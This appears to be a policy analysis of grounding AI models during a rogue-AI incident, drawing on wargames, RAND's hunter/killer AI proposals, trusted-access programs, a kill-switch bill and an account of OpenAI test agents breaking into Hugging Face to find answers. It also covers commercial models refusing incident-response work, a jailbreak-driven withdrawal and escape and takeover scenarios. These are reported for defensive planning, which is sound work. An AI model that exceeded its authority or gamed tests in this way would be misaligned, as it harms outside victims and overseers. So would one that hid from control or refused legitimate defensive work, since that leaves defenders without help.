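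RAND's players mostly discussed shutting down machines the AI could control, such as robots and vehicles, rather than AI models related to the attacker. The exercise therefore supports targeted shutdowns in general more than it supports grounding.

A second game has produced a more discouraging result. It was based on the *AI 2027* scenario, in which self-improving AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen players, who took roles such as the US president and the president's chief of staff. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined that it had to put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests.

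At another session, in Washington, D.C., the AI openly went rogue. The players, who included AI researchers and former officials, responded by shutting down AI around the world and unplugging the servers. This took a few months of game time. By then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers, and the players had shut down every other AI that might have been able to fight it. At the end, they largely agreed that it would probably outmaneuver everyone else and regain power.

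Opponents of grounding can say that the players in this game disarmed themselves and missed the attacker. Advocates can reply that the shutdown took months, and that a faster one might have caught the AI before it hid. The game can't settle this, because nobody replayed the crisis with a quicker shutdown or with some AI systems left running.

The ending was also the players' judgment, and they had no way to test whether a hidden AI could really recover. Adler also points out that a person playing a superintelligent AI will probably think of worse plans than the AI would. The result depends on the starting conditions too. In another session of the game, an unusually cautious and competent US government negotiated an international pause, and the human side won easily.

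Smith and colleagues use RAND's games only to find out which facts, tools and plans people would want in a crisis, and the officials among the players were well placed to answer that. The Washington session also gives some reason to think that a worldwide shutdown would be slow and incomplete. But neither game can show how likely a takeover is, or whether grounding would make one more likely to succeed.

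### Denying the attacker allies and computing power

Even if grounding doesn't reach every copy, its advocates can argue that it weakens the copies that remain. An escaped AI needs computers to run on, accounts to act through and perhaps other AI systems to help it. Barnett and colleagues suggest making these harder to get, for example by having cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms check that their customers are real people. Related models could help an escaped AI get around these checks, because many of them already work through the accounts of customers who have passed.

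Related models could also help a rogue AI without direct contact with it. OpenAI's agents left messages, credentials and tools where other agents later found and used them. A rogue AI could do the same on purpose, leaving instructions wherever related models were likely to read them. Grounded models would never read these instructions, so grounding could stop this help even if nobody knew where the rogue AI was.

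Computing power may be harder for the attacker to replace. Gruetzemacher expects that an AI running across thousands of household devices would be very slow. The data centers that run related models would suit it much better, since they already have the right chips and software. To keep it out of those data centers, operators who ground the models would also have to disconnect the machines or turn them off. If they only stop serving customers, they leave powerful machines idle and connected to the network, where a rogue AI could try to take them over.

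How much the attacker loses therefore depends more on what the related models can reach than on how capable they are. An escaped copy has its own skills, so related models would be useful to it mainly for their access and the computers they run on. Grounding a model that holds passwords to thousands of customers' networks could deny the attacker a great deal, but if a model only reads logs on an isolated computer, grounding it would deny the attacker almost nothing and the defenders would still lose its analysis.

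## The case for keeping a vetted defensive reserve running

Officials could ground related models for most people and still keep a defensive reserve of vetted AI systems running. Supporters of a reserve can accept both that related models may be dangerous and that defenders may be too slow without AI. Under their approach, officials would decide in advance which systems to trust and who may use them, because they won't have time in the first hours of an attack.

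The reserve could be a grounded model that stays on for approved defenders, another developer's model installed on the defenders' own machines, or AI built specifically for defense.

### Keeping a grounded model on for approved defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic block some security work by default, because a defender testing a break-in and a criminal planning one may make the same request. Both companies relax these blocks for users whose identity and work they have checked. Officials could order a developer to cut off everyone except these already approved users.

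OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026. According to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company was expanding it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals go through an automated identity check, and users who want the most permissive models must provide further proof that they work in cyber defense.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows that approved users get more help with cybersecurity tasks. When asked for a program that exploits a published software flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. The version for approved users wrote the program but would not run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists, did both. OpenAI still blocks approved users from activities such as stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems.

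Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Approved users per organization | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
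| Specialized Access | Authorized break-in tests on systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic does not list total enrollment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that about 200 organizations had access to Mythos in June, before Anthropic opened that class of model to the wider program.

Most defenders would need only Defense Access, but even a two-day wait is long in a crisis. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about two days, so a victim who applied at the first sign of trouble might have heard back as the attack ended. Customers who reach Mythos through an outside cloud provider wait about five more business days. OpenAI gave no approval time in either announcement, though its automated check of individuals may be quick. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program after the intrusion.

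An organization that already has Defense Access can give it to more staff without applying again. Outside help is harder to bring in because Anthropic's approval covers work on an organization's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the models for its clients must apply separately for each service, and Anthropic aims to decide those applications in about a week. The higher tiers also have seat limits. If an organization using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its staff lose the special access until it complies, so a team that hurriedly added people during an attack could lock itself out.

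Approved access could therefore work as a reserve for organizations that enrolled before the attack, but much less well for those that first needed it that day. It would also require a decision, not part of either program, to keep the models running for approved users. Both companies' programs loosen the safeguards on models that are already running, so an order that withdrew a model completely would take it from approved users too.

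### A different model on the defenders' own machines

Defenders could instead keep a downloaded model from another developer. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, recommends that incident responders keep a vetted model on their own machines as a backup, because a commercial model's safeguards may stop them from examining an attack. This happened to Hugging Face, which switched to a self-hosted model. Kelley also said that no leading developer offered responders a verified way around these safeguards. She overstated this, since OpenAI's program already covered malware analysis, but the program did not help victims who had not joined.

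A grounding order would create the same need for a backup, and a self-hosted model would keep running during the order as long as the defenders' machines had power. The attacker's files and any stolen passwords would also stay inside the defenders' systems.

This independence has drawbacks. An organization has to own computers that can run a large model, and that model will probably give weaker results than the newest commercial models. The organization also has to choose its model before an attack. ThreatDown, a security software company, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers advertised them as free of guardrails. Users had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. A team searching that collection for the first time during an attack would have little chance to check whether someone had tampered with the model it chose.

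Few hospitals or water companies could vet a model themselves, so they would probably rely on a government or a specialist firm. Governments may not be ready to do this either. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed model for cyberattacks. The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks, so they had to rely on its developer's account. They concluded that governments need their own capacity to evaluate models. The scenario did not involve a rogue AI, but a government would need the same capacity to certify a model for a reserve.

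### AI built to fight a rogue AI

A reserve could also contain AI built for defense from the start. Nouri's proposed power-grid monitors are a modest version. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a far more ambitious one. The RAND paper covers only the most extreme case, in which a rogue AI is spreading around the world and threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. It considers measures the United States could carry out alone and at short notice.

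Vermeer discusses two kinds of specialized AI. One kind, "digital vermin", is an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist. Digital vermin would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to break into computers and modify themselves fast enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would include a kill switch so that people could get rid of them afterward, but Vermeer treats the switch as optional because the rogue AI might find it and use it against them.

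A "hunter/killer AI" would follow the rogue AI from machine to machine and delete it. It would need to be good at breaking into computers, strong enough to defeat an opponent that adapts, and under human control. Vermeer thinks it may be impossible to make it both strong enough and controllable. If it had to wait for permission or stay within strict limits, it could lose to an AI that does neither, but without limits it could become a second rogue AI. Other AI systems could supervise it, though this might also make it too weak.

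The hunter would have an important advantage in computing power, because people could give it entire data centers, while a rogue AI may have to steal computing power from scattered and defended devices. Vermeer suggests that this might make up for the limits on the hunter's behavior. Grounding could add to the advantage by freeing the computers that ran the grounded models. But the hunter would lose the advantage if officials had already cut power to the data centers or disconnected them, as Gruetzemacher's framework allows in a serious incident.

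Vermeer judges specialized AI "relatively more likely to be effective" than the two other options in the paper, but both of those are weak. One is to shut down the global internet, which has so many alternative routes that a capable AI could probably keep communicating. The other is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Reaching a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take roughly 150 detonations, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack.

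Vermeer calls the specialized tools "highly speculative". Their technical requirements are mostly unknown, and nobody can say whether they would beat a sophisticated opponent. They could also have unintended effects, escape control or contain weaknesses that the rogue AI exploits. He concludes more broadly that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis and, above all, prevent one, because no existing tool is likely to be reliable.

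The trusted-access programs could not supply such a hunter, because it would have to break into other people's computers and stay there, which OpenAI blocks even for approved users. Developers would have to remove those limits or train a separate model, and they could hardly test a self-spreading program realistically without risking its escape. For now, a reserve would have to consist of ordinary models that help people investigate and repair.

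### What shutdown powers provide for defenders

Officials can keep a reserve running only if their legal powers let them ground models selectively. The US government had no procedure for doing so in June 2026, when it used an export-control order against Anthropic's two most powerful models. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called that power "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and complained that it offered no option between inaction and a complete shutdown.

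Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a replacement on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop a model completely or cut off particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order them to act after a serious incident. The bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power.

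The bill contains no exemption for defensive users, but several provisions would make one possible. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the secretary could choose something milder than a shutdown. A company that can suspend individual accounts can presumably also leave selected accounts open. When the department writes its rules for companies, it must consider requiring milder measures, such as disabling one capability of a model or moving dependent work to a backup system. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

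These provisions have gaps. The department would have to consider the risk to infrastructure when writing the rules, but the bill doesn't expressly require the secretary to consider it when issuing an order. An order could therefore be proportionate to the incident and still take a hospital's defenses offline. The bill also suggests an earlier version of the same model as a possible backup, but that version could share the fault. In the fictional case in *Deployment Corrections*, the developer refused to make that substitution.

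Defenders would have no formal way to object. Only the company that received the order could ask the department to reconsider. It would have 48 hours to ask, and the department would then have five days to decide. The order would stay in force throughout, so a mistake could last a week before the department had to answer. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, which would discourage it from quietly keeping defenders connected.

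The bill would not cover most self-hosted models, because an organization that runs a downloaded model for its own use, such as a hospital, is not selling AI services. Two related bills would not protect defenders either, at least as described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). The FRONTIER Act addresses risk before a model's release, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require companies to report dangerous events.

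Congress could close the main gap with a short amendment that requires the secretary to consider approved defenders before issuing an order and lets those defenders ask for an exemption. Officials would still have to decide whether the model was safe enough for anyone to keep using.

### When the model itself is suspect

Trusted-access programs vet the people who use a model, which doesn't resolve the doubts about the model itself that lead to a grounding order. A model that may be helping the attacker is no safer when an honest hospital engineer uses it. It might even be more dangerous in the reserve than in general use, because approved defenders work on the networks under attack and get versions that refuse less.

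Supporters of a reserve can reply that defenders should then use a model from a different developer, if it is independent enough of the rogue AI. They can also limit what a reserve model may do, so that a disloyal one causes less harm. Anthropic already sells access to Mythos with strict limits. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background for one task. Customers receive only a particular result, such as an alert or a suggested patch, and cannot give the model other instructions. In Anthropic's own scanning product, a person must approve every patch.

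Anthropic designed these limits to stop customers from misusing an honest model. Most would do little against a dishonest one, which could still write a patch with a hidden flaw. Defenders who distrusted the model would have to restrict the model itself. They could give it copies of the logs on a computer with no passwords and no network connection. It could suggest which machines to isolate, but people would check the evidence and carry out the work.

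With these limits, a disloyal model couldn't attack anything directly, but it could still mislead defenders by leaving out the most important traces. Such omissions are harder to catch than bad patches. Defenders could plant known traces in the logs to see whether the model reported them, or give the same logs to an unrelated model. These checks and human approval take time, so a reserve model would probably be more useful for analysis than for containment within seconds, which ordinary security software would have to handle.

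### Theft and staleness

A reserve would be an obvious target for the rogue AI, which would know that anyone still using a powerful model was probably working against it. If it stole a defender's account, it would gain access to a model that ordinary customers had lost. One attack on a shared reserve could also disable many defenders.

Developers already protect these accounts more strictly than ordinary ones. OpenAI requires users of its most permissive models to log in with a method that resists phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to steal passwords. Anthropic requires the same for its higher tiers, along with background checks and devices that the organization controls. Digital keys for Defense Access must expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 Anthropic will no longer accept them. A stolen seven-day key could otherwise work throughout the most important part of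 a crisis. However, organizations attest to these controls themselves, and some may overstate how well they apply them.

Defenders can also avoid depending on one system. If hospitals, banks and power companies kept different models on separate machines, the rogue AI would have to defeat each model. But every additional model needs vetting, and a small organization is likely to protect its copy less well than a large developer would. Critical organizations could reasonably keep both an account with a developer and a simple offline backup.

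A reserve that nobody uses will also become outdated. OpenAI offered approved defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber in May and GPT-6 Cyber by November, so a model vetted in spring and then left unused would have been well out of date by winter. Staff forget how to use tools they never touch, and may discover during an attack that the backup cannot read their current logs.

Daily use is the natural way to check that the reserve is still useful. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the alliance has used up to 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in a month. People who work with a model that much will notice when it stops being useful. For organizations with less money, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment in September that includes subsidized access, training and technical support.

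Daily use makes it harder to keep a reserve model separate, because the model will handle untrusted files, connect to more systems, and give the attacker more chances to study it. Updates also tend to bring in the newest models, which are likely to be the most similar to a rogue AI from the same developer. An organization could use the newest model for everyday work and test an older, unrelated one every few months. The older model would find fewer flaws, but it might still be good enough to read logs while the newest model was grounded.

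### Who counts as a defender

Someone has to decide who may use the reserve, and past decisions have left out organizations one would expect to be included. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA did not have access to Mythos, although some other government agencies did. CISA helps protect American banks and power plants, and its director would help carry out shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act.

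OpenAI says it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to vet applicants mainly through objective criteria and automated checks, so that small organizations can join as well as large ones. Anthropic relies more on judgment. According to the October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and whether someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every application for the top tier with the US government, which could make a foreign utility's defense depend on American approval.

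Officials could reduce these problems by setting and publishing the criteria before a crisis. They could also give temporary emergency access to victims who had never applied, and have a person review that access within hours. A rogue AI could pose as a victim to get this access, so emergency users should get only the most limited tools, such as a service that reads logs and returns findings.

Security companies could also extend the reserve to their customers by using approved models on their behalf. A small clinic would then be covered through its security provider without needing its own account, as long as the provider had obtained approval for that service in advance. This would also help address the complaint that nobody can predict whom an attacker will hit next.

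But the more people the reserve covers, the less a grounding achieves. With a few dozen users, officials could watch nearly everything the models did, but most victims would have to manage without the models. With many thousands of users, the models would again be running on a large share of important networks, and the rogue AI would need to steal only one user's account. A sensible compromise would be to give many defenders narrow tools that only analyze what they receive, and to let a much smaller group use models that can act on a network.

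## What the Hugging Face intrusion shows about defenders' need for AI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. When Hugging Face's security team investigated, the leading commercial models it tried refused much of the work, so the team switched to a Chinese open-weight model. No grounding order was in effect, but the team had lost its best tools in the middle of a crisis, much as it would have under one.

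Both sides of the grounding dispute can cite this episode, but how strongly it supports either one depends on when the team used AI. AI in use before the team locked the agents out may have helped stop the attack, while AI used afterward could only have helped the team clean up and understand what had happened.

### Detection over a weekend

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate likely attacks from everyday noise in its security alerts. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits this system with flagging the break-in by connecting several signals.

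Hugging Face's longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, makes the detection look less successful. According to a summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several layers of security software picked up signs of the agents. But the system didn't raise the priority of these alerts enough, and nobody connected them during the attack.

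The two accounts are compatible if the AI flagged the break-in late, or if its warning took a long time to reach a person. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on Saturday, July 11. By 22:43 UTC that day they had administrator access to several groups of internal servers. The record of their activity ends more than 39 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on Monday. Hugging Face later listed among its improvements an alert system that pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the old system had not done so that weekend, so faster paging might have saved more time than a better model.

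The AI still seems to have been useful. If Hugging Face's system had missed the agents, they might have had several more days inside, because the next known alarm was OpenAI's own, on July 19. But they might have had only a few more hours, because other security software had also registered signs of the intrusion and the staff were back at work on Monday.

Sorting alerts is the only use of AI in the response that clearly came before containment. Hugging Face didn't name the model that does this. If the model runs on the company's own machines, a grounding order would probably not have affected it. If it is a commercial model that runs on a developer's servers, an order covering that developer would have removed the one AI tool that probably helped stop the attack.

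### Containment before the main analysis

The security team contained the attack by cutting network access. Around the same time, it obtained some of the agents' own logs, which were stored on an outside computer the agents were using as a base. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying it retrieved them during its "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion". The company relied on these logs to reconstruct the attack, so it must have done most of that work after the team had begun to counter the attack.

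| Step | When | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the break-in | July 11–13, before containment | A language model sorted alerts and flagged the break-in |
| Cutting network access and retrieving the agents' logs | By July 13 | Nothing reported |
| Reading the logs | Mostly after containment | Commercial models refused much of the work, and an open-weight model did it |
| Replacing stolen credentials and rebuilding servers | During and after containment | The log analysis showed which credentials the agents had touched |

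Press accounts differ on whether the open-weight model helped contain the attack. The headline of Shen (2026), *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credits the model with containment, and Fortune (2026) wrote that Hugging Face used it "to combat the attack it was experiencing". A later EconoTimes article, *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026), places the model's work after the security team had contained the intrusion, which fits the company's own account better. The team may also have used AI on its own logs earlier, but this would have helped with containment only if it showed them what to disconnect.

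The later analysis still had practical value, though, because the attacker was running the whole time. OpenAI didn't begin stopping its tests until July 19, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. If the security team had missed a stolen password, the agents could have used it to get back in.

Hugging Face's team seems to have been thorough. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, Hugging Face had already done so. That exchange, on July 20, was how OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. By then the agents had spent most of a week attacking OpenAI's internal network instead, so it is hard to say whether they stayed out of Hugging Face because they couldn't return or because they had stopped trying.

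### What the commercial models refused

To have a model read the logs, the team had to send it large amounts of real attack material, such as the agents' commands and malicious code. The team first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. Hugging Face reported that the services' safety filters blocked these requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

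The company did not name the models at first. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), its July 27 account identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Noze adds that the filters treated taking an exploit apart the same way as launching one.

Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues that refusals send analysts back to working by hand, and that having to switch models delayed Hugging Face's response. It isn't clear how long the delay was, but Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and was describing the results of its analysis by July 16. If the team started on the logs after containment, the refusals, the switch and the analysis together took about three days at most.

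### What the open-weight model did

The replacement was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Hugging Face ran a compressed version on its own computers, so using the model did not send the attack material, or the stolen credentials in it, outside the company.

The attacking agents had scrambled much of their traffic. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to work out the scrambling, decode the hidden programs and build a tool for looking through the results. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

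That is Hugging Face's own estimate, and nobody did the same work by hand for comparison, but it is plausible. The full record has about 17,600 actions. At one minute per action, one analyst would need more than 290 hours and a team of ten would need more than three working days, not counting the time to work out the scrambling.

The decoding also helped with the cleanup. According to noze, a simple search of the logs revealed only a quarter of the secrets that the team found after reproducing the agents' key. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials from the simple search, it might have left many stolen ones in use while the agents were still running.

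But a team that doesn't know which passwords an attacker has stolen can replace all of them. As a precaution, Hugging Face replaced more credentials than it knew the agents had taken. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the training organization SANS, writes for SANS that the company also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had left test code that the team could not tell apart from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

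Even with a capable model, Hugging Face handled part of the cleanup by replacing whatever it couldn't confirm was safe. Defenders could do the same during a grounding, but they would have to replace more. That would be expensive for a company and could be dangerous for a hospital that has to take working systems offline.

### How a refusal differs from a grounding

In both cases, defenders suddenly lose their most capable tools because of a rule meant to stop somebody else, and the attacker doesn't have to follow it. Randolph Barr, the security chief of Cequence Security, told SecureWorld that the attacking agent worked without restrictions while safety filters blocked the people investigating it.

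However, a refusal takes away much less than a grounding would. Claude was still running, and Hugging Face's staff could have used it for ordinary programming or for any parts of the investigation it accepted. A grounding would also shut down coding assistants and any security products built on the model. It would affect every organization at once, so thousands of teams might be looking for a substitute and outside experts on the same day.

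A refusal is also easier to reverse than a grounding order. A developer can loosen its filters for a customer it trusts, as OpenAI did when it added Hugging Face to its trusted-access program after the incident. Under an order, the developer would need permission from officials, who would be worried about the model rather than the customer.

The refusals also came from models that a grounding would probably have spared. The attackers were OpenAI models, so an order limited to related models would have left Claude available, but Claude refused to help Hugging Face. Switching to another developer's model is the obvious way to keep working during a grounding, but it only helps if that model will do the task, so defenders should test this in advance.

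Officials could not have issued a targeted order in time anyway, because Hugging Face contained the attack a week before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. On July 16 Hugging Face still didn't know whether the attacker was a commercial model that someone had manipulated or an open-weight one, so it couldn't rule out that the agents were also running on GLM-5.2.

### Did losing the leading models matter?

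Opponents of grounding can point out that the team lost time on models that wouldn't help and then had to get another one working during an emergency. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to do this, because its business is hosting AI models, and it had suitable computers and people who knew how to run a large model on them. A regional hospital in the same position might have had no AI for days.

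Advocates of grounding can reply that the substitute was good enough. GLM-5.2 came from a developer whose models were generally behind the leading American ones, and most of the attack came from an unreleased OpenAI model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month. GLM-5.2 still helped decode the attack and reconstruct it in hours. Defenders evidently don't need a model as strong as the attacker's to analyze the traces of an attack.

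The best test would be to give the same logs to GLM-5.2 and to a version of Claude without the filters, then compare what each found and how long it took. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so the episode shows that GLM-5.2 could do the job but not how much better or faster a leading model would have been.

I put more weight on the second reading for this task. The security team had already locked the agents out, so a delay of hours, or even a day or two, was unlikely to change the outcome much. The same delay before the lockout could have led to far more damage.

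The attacker also made the analysis easier than a rogue AI attempting a takeover would. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent the cloud service a potentially destructive command, it requested a simulation instead of the real action. It also left logs that the defenders could retrieve. An AI that expected resistance might delete its logs or fill them with false leads, which would be more likely to mislead defenders using a weaker model.

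A speaker on a SANS panel went further and denied that the model had gone rogue. He argued that it did what it was told and that the failure was in testing and containment. This is hard to accept because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the written reasoning of an agent that recognized it was attacking an outside company and called this "arguably unauthorized". That is enough to call the agents rogue, but they had no apparent reason to interfere with Hugging Face's investigation.

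### How far open-weight models trail

If defenders can fall back on open-weight models during a grounding, the harm to their defense depends on how far those models are behind the leading ones. OpenAI has said the best of them are only a few months behind in cyber capability. In August it wrote that many outside models, including open-source ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities" to the models in the incident.

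OpenAI has a reason to stress the advantage of leading models, because it sells access to them, but also a reason to describe the gap as small, because it urges customers to strengthen their defenses before attackers catch up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has compared recent open-weight and leading models on "cyber ranges", practice networks where a model has to carry out a long attack. OpenAI (2026) included a chart of the results in its announcement about Hugging Face, as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to sustain complex attacks over long periods.

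Cyber ranges measure skill at attacking, however, and a model that is poor at breaking into networks may still be good at reading logs. Tests of how well models investigate break-ins, such as SecRespond, are closer to the work Hugging Face needed done. Comparing leading and open-weight models on that kind of work would better show how much a grounding would weaken defenders.

Whether a model can do the particular job also matters more than how many months behind it is. GLM-5.2 was good enough to decode the agents' traffic, so a model several months ahead might only have been faster or missed less. For harder work, such as combining minor bugs, which set Mythos apart in Cloudflare's tests, a few months can decide whether the model succeeds at all. If a rogue AI were getting in through a combination of unknown flaws, defenders with an older open-weight model might not find that combination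 in time.

This suggests that a grounding would hinder defenders little in log analysis and more in the search for new flaws. The gap will also change with each release, so the July result is already weak evidence of how current open-weight models compare with the current leading ones.

A small gap doesn't simply favor grounding, either, because criminals can download the same substitutes as defenders.

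### How the companies and security specialists responded

OpenAI encouraged other defenders to apply for trusted access and experiment with its models before an emergency. Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly on the refusals, though its Defense Access tier now covers the kind of work its models refused.

Hugging Face instead advised defenders to choose and check a capable model before an incident, one that they can run on their own computers. It said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its complaints on to the developers.

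An article in Cyber Security News likewise accepts that the filters should exist but warns companies not to let their response to an attack depend on an exception to them.

Lee is blunter: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He helped produce a review of the incident by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group. The review draws on a firsthand account from Hugging Face's response team and on advice from more than 50 security leaders. Its support for open-weight models is more credible than Hugging Face's own, because Hugging Face's business depends on them. Some of the specialists also have a stake in these models. Mari DeGrazia, who also recommends local models for investigations, teaches a SANS course on using them.

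A tested local model would have helped Hugging Face with the logs, but the company lost far more time over the weekend before anyone responded. Lee explains that each of the agents' early probes looked too minor on its own to trigger a serious alert. The review proposes filling networks with decoys, such as fake passwords, user accounts and groups of servers. Legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy, so anything that does is probably an intruder. AI agents also can't easily tell decoys from the real thing.

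The review also recommends that companies decide in advance who may shut an AI agent down, so that the person on duty doesn't have to seek permission. Neither this rule nor a decoy needs a language model, so both would still be in place on the first day of a grounding.

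## What the June 2026 Claude withdrawal cost defenders, and where users went

A month before the break-in at Hugging Face, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models from every customer at once. This is the closest real case to a sudden grounding, although no AI had gone rogue. Opponents of grounding predict that defenders would suffer and that users would move to foreign models, and the withdrawal allows a rough check on both predictions.

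Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anyone could use Fable, but Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of organizations doing defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received an export-control directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Later that day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive.

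The directive did not require Anthropic to withdraw either model from American customers. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An order that exempted defenders could fail in the same way if the developer had no list of them.

Anthropic's other models kept running, including Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable general model. On June 26 the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that these were more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and both models came back on July 1. Most customers had gone 19 days without them, while the organizations that regained Mythos 5 first had gone about two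 weeks without it.

### The reason for the order

The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to word requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

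Anthropic replied that Fable had done nothing special. When the company ran the same tasks on other models, several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic also argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything new.

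This is a strong answer to the Amazon report, but a weaker one to the worry that someone who got past the safeguards once might do so again for something worse. Anthropic responded to that worry by saying that its filters block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, so a narrow jailbreak often reaches only the harmless requests in that margin. The company had an obvious interest in this account, but the government published no evidence against it.

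Like the 737 MAX grounding, the restrictions ended with a fix. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to 9to5Mac, the company also agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so Fable came back slightly less useful to defenders who used it for that work.

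Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks so that governments and companies can agree on which ones are serious. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Officials could also use the first criterion when deciding whether to ground a model, because withdrawing a model to stop misuse achieves little if attackers can do the same thing with one that stays available.

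### What defenders said they lost

On June 14, two days after the order, a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, counted 54 signatures. SC Media later counted 126, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security and 21 from chief executives.

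The signatories wanted the government to lift the order and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically in future. Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge U.S. to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026) quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. They thought this was dangerous with China's models only months behind.

They also conceded that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* that many of them regularly used other companies' models and open-source models for security audits.

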